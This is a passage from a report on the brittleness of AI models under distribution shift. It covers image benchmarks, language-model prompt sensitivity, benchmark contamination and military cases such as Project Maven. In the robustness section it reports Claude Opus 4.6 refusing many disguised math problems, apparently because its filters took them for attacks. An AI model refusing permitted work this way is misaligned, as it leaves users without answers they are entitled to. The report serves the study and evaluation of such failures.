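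The limit b also makes the measure narrow. A camouflage net changes many pixels by a large amount, which far exceeds the limit. Shifting the whole picture slightly to one side also far exceeds it, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

Lohn argues for keeping attacks somewhat separate from brittleness, since anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, yet nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Snow also doesn't change how it falls to defeat a camera. But an army's opponent does adapt, so the argument is weaker in defence than elsewhere. Brown and colleagues want evaluators to report both average and worst-case results, and to look for the worst case even when an attack seems unlikely, because it can reveal weaknesses that random damage misses. One result can improve without the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made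 networks much more stable under ordinary small changes.

### New photographs

A more realistic test uses new pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet's categories and tried to match the original process as closely as possible. They used the same website and a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. Every network was less accurate on the new pictures. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

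Chance could account for only about one point of this drop. Overfitting to the old test set also seems unlikely to explain it, even though developers had spent years tuning networks against that set. Overfitting should have made the newest networks lose the most, because they had the most tuning behind them, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that networks are sensitive to small details of how people select a test set.

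Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new pictures to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of people who agree that a picture shows its label. They estimated it from about ten people per picture. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that such noisy estimates bias the match. The paper compares this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair ones ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The selected coins look rigged but are still fair. Similarly, the raw pool from the website held many doubtful pictures, and some passed by luck. With 40 people per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop thus came from pictures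 that people also found less clear.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), by contrast, deliberately made large changes in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the rotation, background and camera angle chosen at random. Networks trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45% worse on the resulting 50,000 pictures than on ImageNet in the 113 categories the two collections share.

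Later work also reduced this figure. The reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) suggested that ObjectNet's scenes may contain more objects on average, which would make it less clear what a network should name. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), performance improves by 20 to 30% when the networks see only the object. But cropping also removes most of the background, which is one of the things ObjectNet was designed to vary, so the correction does not separate the effect of clutter from that of unfamiliar surroundings.

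Unusual viewing angles alone reduce recognition accuracy. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered three-dimensional models of objects against a plain background, each from 12 random directions. One network recognised 21.4% of the views but 43.9% of the objects from at least one direction. Twelve attempts would raise any network's score somewhat, so the gap overstates the effect of viewing angle.

### Satellites, regions and years

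*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the collection most relevant to military work. It contains ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice. For example, the average accuracy of a tissue-slide classifier falls from 93.2% to 70.3% at a new hospital, and that of a wheat detector falls from 63.3% to 49.6% in new countries.

In the satellite data set, a network sorts images into 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. It trains on images from before 2013. The table gives its accuracy at new locations, first for images from the same years and then for images from 2016 onwards.

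| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

The overall figure fell by less than seven points, but the figure for Africa fell by 37. Few training images came from Africa, but few came from Oceania either, and the network still performed best there. Koh and colleagues suspect that Africa had changed more over those years and that its buildings looked less like the rest of the training data. Part of the drop may be due to label shift, since the African images show many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities.

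Worst-group accuracy, the measure on which the Waterbirds network did so badly, is meant to catch failures like this one. With regions as the groups, the satellite network's worst-group accuracy fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. But measuring it in 2013 would not have revealed the problem, because Africa was then among the network's best regions. The large gap between regions appeared only with images of Africa from the later period.

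The measure is also limited because someone has to name the groups beforehand, and because the lowest score tends to understate the model's true accuracy on its worst group when groups are small. If a detector is right 80% of the time in each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests it on 100 pictures from each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 74% through chance alone.

A low score on new data may mean only that the new data are harder, a problem that also affected the new ImageNet test set. To address this, Koh and colleagues trained a second satellite network on the same number of images, half of them from the later period. In its worst region in that period, it scored 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the original network. The shift therefore accounts for at least 16 of the 26 points. The remaining ten may reflect harder images, or the second network having to learn both periods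 from the same number of examples.

Koh and colleagues chose data sets where performance fell substantially, so the size of these drops is not typical of shifts in general. They also list data sets they left out because the shift had little effect on performance, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. WILDS therefore shows that ordinary changes of place and time can cause large failures, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

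### Accuracy on the line

A more accurate network usually does better on shifted data as well, so a high score there may be no sign of robustness. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relation well for their new ImageNet test set, in percentage points:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A network with 74.2% on the original test should therefore get about 62% on the new one. If it gets 66%, it is four points above the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls this surplus effective robustness. In symbols, with β for the line fitted to ordinary networks,

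effective robustness of f = accuracy of f under shift − β(held-out accuracy of f)

The four points of effective robustness may still be worthless. Suppose engineers produced the network by applying a special training method to ResNet-152, which scores 78.3% on the original test and 67.0% on the new one. The method would have raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy on both tests, to 74.2% and 66%. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* adds relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes, which here is minus one point. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. Few of the 204 models in the paper's comparison did so, and none improved both by much.

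In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where accuracies otherwise bunch together. On this scale, a line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the new ImageNet test set and 98.4% on the satellite images, which were scored by accuracy in the worst region. Training for longer, or on more pictures from the same source, only moved a model along the line.

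If the detectors on offer all lie on one line for snow, the one with the best desert score is also the army's best choice for the north, even though that score overstates how well it will do there. The gap between desert and northern accuracy can be large, as the satellite results show. To measure that gap, the army would need labelled pictures from the north, and with those it could test the detector directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating accuracy without labels, from how often pairs of models agree on the new pictures.

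Under some shifts, accuracy on the new data has no linear relationship with held-out accuracy. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, and heavily altering the training pictures only reduced it. The linear relationship also did not hold for CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise. For photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, a line explained 88% of the variation between models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% between models trained from scratch.

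The relation can also reverse. In the previous section's worked example, the rule with the better desert score, 95% against 85%, did worse wherever the background was misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant or shortcut features can produce such a negative correlation. An evaluator with only the held-out scores cannot tell which case applies.

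### Confidence under shift

Accuracy leaves out whether a model's confidence is a fair guide to its mistakes. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the N test pictures into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

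ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of pictures in bin b. Suppose the detector's confidence averages 96% over the desert, where it is right 96% of the time, and 88% over snow, where it is right 61% of the time. Its calibration error in the desert may be close to zero. In the snow it is at least 27 points, whatever the bins.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods of estimating a model's confidence under increasingly strong data shift. Calibration tended to worsen along with accuracy, and good calibration on held-out data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. The usual repair, rescaling a trained network's confidences to fit held-out data, was not enough once the data changed. Averaging several separately trained networks degraded less than most alternatives.

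A model with a low calibration error is not necessarily useful. On a balanced set, a detector that answers at random with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calculating the error also requires correct labels from the new location, so an operator in the field cannot use it to check whether the model's current confidence scores are reliable.

### Gradual or sudden?

These measurements bear on Lohn's claim that neural networks are "not so brittle". He based it partly on the experiment described earlier, in which accuracy mostly fell gradually as he damaged pictures more heavily. All five networks were less accurate when many small patches covered a picture than when one large patch hid the same area. Accuracy stayed comparatively steady for two of the networks when the brightness changed, and for two others when he added noise.

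As his second piece of evidence, he compares the word error rates of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, with those of people who transcribed the same recordings.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

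Lohn interprets this as a gradual decline, about as large as the one in people. The table supports him on accents from India, but in real noise the system made about four times as many errors as on clear speech, while people's errors only doubled. Lohn cautions that the system may have trained on similar accents and noise, so the recordings may not have been fully out-of-distribution. Separate sets of recordings also cannot show whether a decline is gradual, because nothing was measured between quiet and noisy.

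The picture experiment does have a scale of strengths, but a smooth average can hide sudden failures. Suppose a hundred of the thousand pictures fail at each step. The network goes from right to wrong on each picture in a single step, yet average accuracy falls steadily, by ten percentage points at a time. Lohn's thousand pictures were unrelated, so their breaking points were spread out. Pictures from one deployment share the same ground, light and season, so if the detector relies on churned sand, many of them may fail together on the first day of snow.

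His averages also cover all the pictures at once, so they can hide a severe fall in one group. The overall satellite score fell by 6.7 points over several years, but the fall was gradual in most regions and severe in Africa.

The age of Lohn's networks, however, does not weaken his conclusion. The larger BiT network in the previous section lost 31 points to pixelation, while ResNet-50 lost 56, so he might well have found a smoother result with newer networks. His conclusion seems right for the average effect of blur, noise and similar damage. It does not extend to shifts that break a shortcut, or to every group of inputs, and those are the cases that make people call a model brittle.

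Lohn's proposal for testers allows for some of this. He suggests rating conditions on a rough scale from in-distribution to very far out-of-distribution, estimating how often each will occur, and setting a required performance for each level. The separate requirements are the valuable part, because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose the desert detector spends 80% of its time over sand with 96% accuracy, 15% over scrub with 90% and 5% over snow with 61%. Its overall accuracy is then 93%.

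### The tests in 2026

The image scores above date from 2019 to 2022, and most come from networks trained on ImageNet or on a benchmark's own training data. The speech scores are older. All of these scores are evidence about how such networks fail and how to measure failure, but not about how well models perform in 2026.

The tests may also have become less reliable with age, because a picture is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, and these collections have been public for years. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's types of damage. Barbu and colleagues forbade any training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that others could recognise copies. Developers who gather training pictures from across the web can still collect test pictures, or very similar ones, without noticing. A rising score on an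 old benchmark may therefore mean that the model is more robust, or only that the test no longer lies outside its training data.

Military evaluators can avoid much of this by keeping their own test pictures secret. Brown and colleagues suggest either sending the developer the pictures without labels and scoring the answers the developer returns, or having the developer deliver the model so that the evaluator doesn't have to share the pictures. They would still use a completely new set for the next round of testing where possible, because developers can tune a model to a test using only its scores.

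## Are large pretrained models less brittle?

The army's detector learned from photographs of a single desert. Many newer systems start from a pretrained model, which learns from a vast general collection of text or pictures, much of it from the web, and is then adapted to a particular job. Such a collection includes snowfields, forests and farm tractors, so fewer of the scenes an army meets should be new to the model. But it may also include the public test sets, or very similar pictures and problems.

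### CLIP and its training data

For images, the best-known evidence that broad data help comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures with captions instead of pictures with labels. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers and computes a similarity s_ij between picture i and caption j. For each picture in a batch, training reduces the penalty

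−log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

which is small when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching penalty applies to each caption. To sort new pictures, an engineer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tractor", and CLIP picks the most similar one.

CLIP lay well above the line that most ImageNet-trained networks follow, so its effective robustness was high, but it differed from those networks in several ways and the cause was unclear. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out training set size, the use of captions and the contrastive penalty described above as explanations for the large gains. When the researchers switched the training pictures from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, robustness changed substantially. They concluded that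 the training distribution accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making large training sets easy to assemble.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well because it was trained on pictures like those in the tests. It removed training pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are. Models trained on the remaining pictures lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained networks of matched performance, so close copies of the test pictures can't explain the gains. But the remaining pictures could still have covered the same styles and settings less closely, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) treated the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

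Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for CLIP. Suppose two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on web pictures, both score 75% on ImageNet's held-out pictures. On the new ImageNet test set, the ImageNet-trained network scores 63%, as the line predicts, and the web-trained network scores 72%. Part of the nine-point gap may arise because the ImageNet-trained network's 75% depended on cues peculiar to ImageNet, which the web-trained network never learned. The web-trained network is still the better choice for the new pictures. But it wasn't trained on ImageNet, so its three-point drop doesn't show what happens when it leaves its training distribution, and doesn't measure brittleness in the way the other network's 12-point drop does.

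### Wording, format and irrelevant detail

A language model generates a reply to a prompt, a passage of text that usually contains instructions and a question. Early studies found that trivial changes to the prompt could make the answers much less accurate. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches plausible prompt formats for those that give the best and worst accuracy. On one task, the gap between the two reached 76 percentage points.

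Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed even less. Their prompts gave a few worked examples before each question, and they varied only the character between the examples, trying 30 in all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each scored 18 to 29 points higher with their best character than with their worst. Scale did not reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 29 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 40 for one with 70 billion.

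GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Guessing would give about 25%. Its average over the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance, so most characters lowered the score by far less than the 45.6 points between "@" and "?".

Part of the sensitivity in such studies comes from how the answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models using 12 wordings of each question. They scored the answers first by conventional rules, such as matching a fixed format, and then by having another language model judge whether the meaning was right. On a science exam, the change in scoring reduced the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across wordings from 28 points to half a point. The conventional rules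 had marked many of its correct answers wrong because they were in an unexpected form.

Their check with human markers is less reassuring for an operator who asks a question only once. The markers assessed the answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. For 73% of the questions, they gave the answers to all 12 wordings the same mark. For the other 27%, the wording affected whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can stay level despite these changes because the gains and losses cancel out.

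A second line of work changes the problem itself. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems from a public set called GSM8K and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models in the study tended to do worse on the variants. In a harder version, adding one irrelevant clause to each problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many readers took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

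The first result has weakened since. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the original question + b × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original)

The difficulty term matters because 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The effect b was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models, and in four of those eight it was explained by the larger numbers in the variants. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, because the sample of originals was small: a score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three points. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, so that finding stands for the models of 2024.

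### The same tests on newer models

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, several from 2025. It also rewrote the problems more deeply, for instance by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, while keeping the numbers and the calculation the same. The table shows how many percentage points five of the configurations lost relative to the original problems.

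| Model | Reworded | New names and numbers | New story | New story, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 11.3 |

Rewording barely lowers these models' scores. The larger losses in the last two columns probably overstate brittleness, because Singh and colleagues filtered the new stories for difficulty. They ran three other models on each story, and if all three were right or all three were wrong, they kept the story only if its similarity to the original fell within a set range. This removes many easy problems, so any model would score lower on what remains, even one that ignored the story. At the strictest filter setting, the average relative loss on the combined rewrites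 rose to about 28%.

The strongest models cope better than the rest with stranger layouts. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text back and forth across a grid. In nearly every case, the prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two of the open-weight models lost 47% and 53%. But Gemini dropped from 99% to 65% on one year's problems when the text ran down and up the columns of the grid instead of along its rows.

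Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. This is still brittleness by this report's definition, although an operator can notice a refusal more easily than a wrong answer.

Recent models do much worse when the question itself is faulty. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways and tested four models from 2024 and 2025. The strongest, o4-mini, got 98% of the originals right and did about as well after rewording, typing errors, new formatting or irrelevant sentences. It did fairly well when the prompt contained contradictory instructions, but its accuracy fell sharply when those instructions were most forceful.

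Some of the altered problems had no answer, so the correct response was to point this out. All four models did so more than 90% of the time when a problem left out essential information. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise (for example, a farmer selling 12 eggs from a basket of 8), three of them, including o4-mini, did so only 7 or 8% of the time, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary problems, pointed out 47% of the impossible premises. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have made such responses less likely, but the models still pointed out missing information under the same prompt.

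Current models are still brittle. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on clean scientific tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%. When the tasks contained an invalid premise, GPT-5.6's score fell by 31 points, more than GPT-5.5's. When the researchers instead tampered with the data and statistical evidence, the accuracy of all eight models fell by 34 to 53 points, but their progress through the steps of the task fell by less than four points. An observer would therefore have seen the models working normally even as they headed towards wrong answers.

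### When the training data are unknown

The engineers who built the desert detector can check their 20,000 pictures, find none with snow, and conclude that a snowfield is out-of-distribution. The developers of most leading pretrained models do not disclose their training data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Without samples of that data, an outside evaluator cannot estimate the distance between domains in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which requires samples from both domains. The evaluator can often tell that an input is unusual in ordinary life, but not whether it was unusual in training.

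The same ignorance undermines held-out tests. If the training data contained some of the test examples, the test is contaminated. Let c be the share of test problems that a model has seen, m its accuracy on those and a its accuracy on unseen ones. Then

reported score = (1 − c)a + cm

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test. If it has seen none of the problems before, its accuracy on unseen problems, a, is 80%. If it has memorised the answers to half of them, a is 60%. An evaluator who doesn't know the memorised share, c, can't tell these cases apart, and only a predicts how the model will do on new work.

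One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in public software, each with tests that a model's repair must pass. OpenAI published it in 2024, and developers across the industry used it to report progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped doing so. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced the original human repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

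The tests were also faulty. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a feature that was described in later release notes but not in the problem.

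Flawed tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, both by unknown amounts, so it is hard to tell whether the score overstates or understates the model's ability. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in it were broken too.

Tests of robustness can become contaminated as well. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic and acknowledged that the problems were public before the model's training cutoff. A small drop in score on the variants might therefore reflect either robust reasoning or familiarity with them.

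### The software around the model

A language model relies on other software to send it prompts and act on its replies. For longer tasks, this software, called a harness or scaffold, also controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a change in its scores around that date does not necessarily mean that the models changed.

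A larger example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that had not been publicly released, using two harnesses. The Standard harness, used for every developer's model, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores.

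| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model's best scores on the same games were thus 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The Standard harness removes something useful, unlike a changed separator, since a person who forgot their reasoning between moves would also play worse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison on that harness is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

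These results are also the strongest evidence here that the newest models can cope with unfamiliar problems. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and it could not have done this by recalling published answers. However, the games all share a format that developers have been able to study since March 2026. ARC Prize also notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world. The games do not test whether a model can cope with an opponent who repaints vehicles.

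### Military inputs

None of the tests above used overhead, infrared or radar imagery, or a military task. If robustness depends on the training distribution, as the CLIP results suggest, web training should help most with images like those common on the web, such as trucks on snowy roads seen from the ground. It should help less with the same trucks seen from directly above, and least with radar, where brightness depends on how surfaces reflect radio waves and captioned examples are presumably rare. A pretrained detector may therefore handle the army's move north far better than the original did, but still fail when the army changes its sensor.

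Armed forces can test whether large pretrained models are less brittle by using their own classified images, which also avoids contamination (test images that were in the training data). The scores would still apply only to the conditions in those images and to the harness the testers used.

Military use of language models is already extensive. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the targeting platform Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. The Department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, but its manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI.

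For such users, the most worrying weakness is the failure to reject false premises, which has also improved least. A misspelled place name or an irrelevant paragraph in an analyst's prompt is now unlikely to cause a leading model to make a mistake, though smaller models that a unit can run on its own computers may be less robust. But if an analyst asks which of three vehicles at a bridge is the missile launcher when none of them is, the tests on mathematics and science suggest that even a strong model may choose one anyway.

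## What brittleness has been seen in military settings?

Most of the public evidence about brittleness in military systems concerns models that find objects in images, such as the desert detector. A convincing case of brittleness needs two scores, one from conditions that suit the model and one from conditions that do not, because a low score alone may only mean that the model is inaccurate. A crash caused by a bug in ordinary code or a wrong command from an operator is a different problem from brittleness, even if the machine also carries learned software.

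### The Air Force missile test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, viewing from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the original report, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) repeated it the same month.

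The 90% figure was the program's confidence and the 25% was its accuracy, though people often read the two as a fall in accuracy. Defense One reports only that the program had earlier performed well in perfect conditions. The two figures show poor calibration. If 90% was the average confidence, it exceeded the accuracy by 65 points, so an operator could not have used the confidence scores to screen out the mistakes.

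The article calls the change a "subtle tweak", but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The number of missiles may also have affected the scoring, though Simpson did not say how the testers scored each picture. If a picture counted as right only when the program found every missile in it, a program that finds each missile 70% of the time, independently, would find all four in only 24% of pictures (0.7⁴). Part of the apparent collapse could then be ordinary inaccuracy under a stricter scoring rule.

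Even so, this is probably a real case of brittleness. Simpson blamed the training data, and a missile looks very different from above than from the side. He also had access to the results and no obvious reason to make his own service's program look worse. But his account was a spoken remark, with no published data to support it.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Department's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video and later produced the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform mentioned in the previous section. In the project's first trial in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week of updates, according to a news report that UAS Vision reposted.

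*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, gives a less flattering account. Special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can find most objects and still raise mostly false alarms, as the desert detector did in a quiet area. These early results mostly show that the model was inaccurate.

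Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower when the military moved them to the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, puts their earlier accuracy in Afghanistan at 70%.

In Ukraine in early 2022, Maven's models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. Manson recounts in a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*) that the Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and its contractors retrained the models, sometimes overnight, after which the scores began to recover.

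The recovery after retraining matters more than the fall because it helps rule out the possibility that the Ukrainian images were too hard. Koh and colleagues used the same check when they trained a second satellite network partly on later images. But Manson gives no score after retraining, and the new satellite images may have been clearer than the old ones. Kraus adds that an American headquarters using Maven passed Ukraine as many as 267 potential targets in a day, but that figure doesn't show how many were real.

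The most quoted figures come from Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to around 30% in snow. Later accounts are less precise. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary, gives the 60% and 84% figures for "objects" rather than tanks. Air Force Times puts Maven's lowest figure at under 30% and attributes it to adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

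These figures fit the two-part definition of brittleness only loosely. Even without snow, Maven was 24 percentage points less accurate than the soldiers, so it was hardly working very well within its bounds. These accounts also don't include the soldiers' accuracy in snow. The case for brittleness would be strong if it stayed near 84%, but if it also halved, to 42%, then the snow was hard for everyone and Maven's drop is little evidence of a problem with its training.

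Manson's account of Maven at sea is harder to classify as brittleness. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and its models can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she told The Wire China that their accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking. That looks like brittleness because the change in the input is small, although a second camera might fix it more cheaply than a better model. She also says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the military's new autonomous drones. Some of the reasons she gives are unrelated to distribution shift: contractors delivered algorithms late, and engineers struggled to fit them to many kinds of drone.

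### Failures with other causes

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the side of the stalled boat, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also reported that a few weeks earlier an autonomous vessel under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

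The OECD's AI incident monitor attributes both accidents to AI malfunctions in its entry *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), which is labelled as AI-generated. In the original reporting, however, one anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software.

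There is better evidence about the cause of the capsizing. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the vessel had received an inadvertent command that turned its engine on. According to a longer account, reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, the command came from an operator on the dock who had disabled a safety lock by mistake. That error can explain the capsizing without distribution shift.

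The stall was an ordinary software fault as far as anyone has reported, but the cause of the collision is unknown. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding over the stalled boat's foredeck. A learned detector might have missed the stalled boat if its training data included no drifting drone boats, but the reports do not establish whether the moving boat had a learned detector or whether it was switched on. The Navy has continued to use boats from one of the two makers for surveillance off Iran, according to Texas Standard's *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool*.

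On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether the AI system Maven had identified the school as a target. The building had once stood inside the perimeter of a neighbouring naval base, and Air Force Times relays reports that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed people, not AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes ageing target databases as part of the problem. If these accounts are right, the strike resulted from an out-of-date record, which even a perfectly robust image model would not have corrected. The Department had given no official explanation when Air Force Times published its report.

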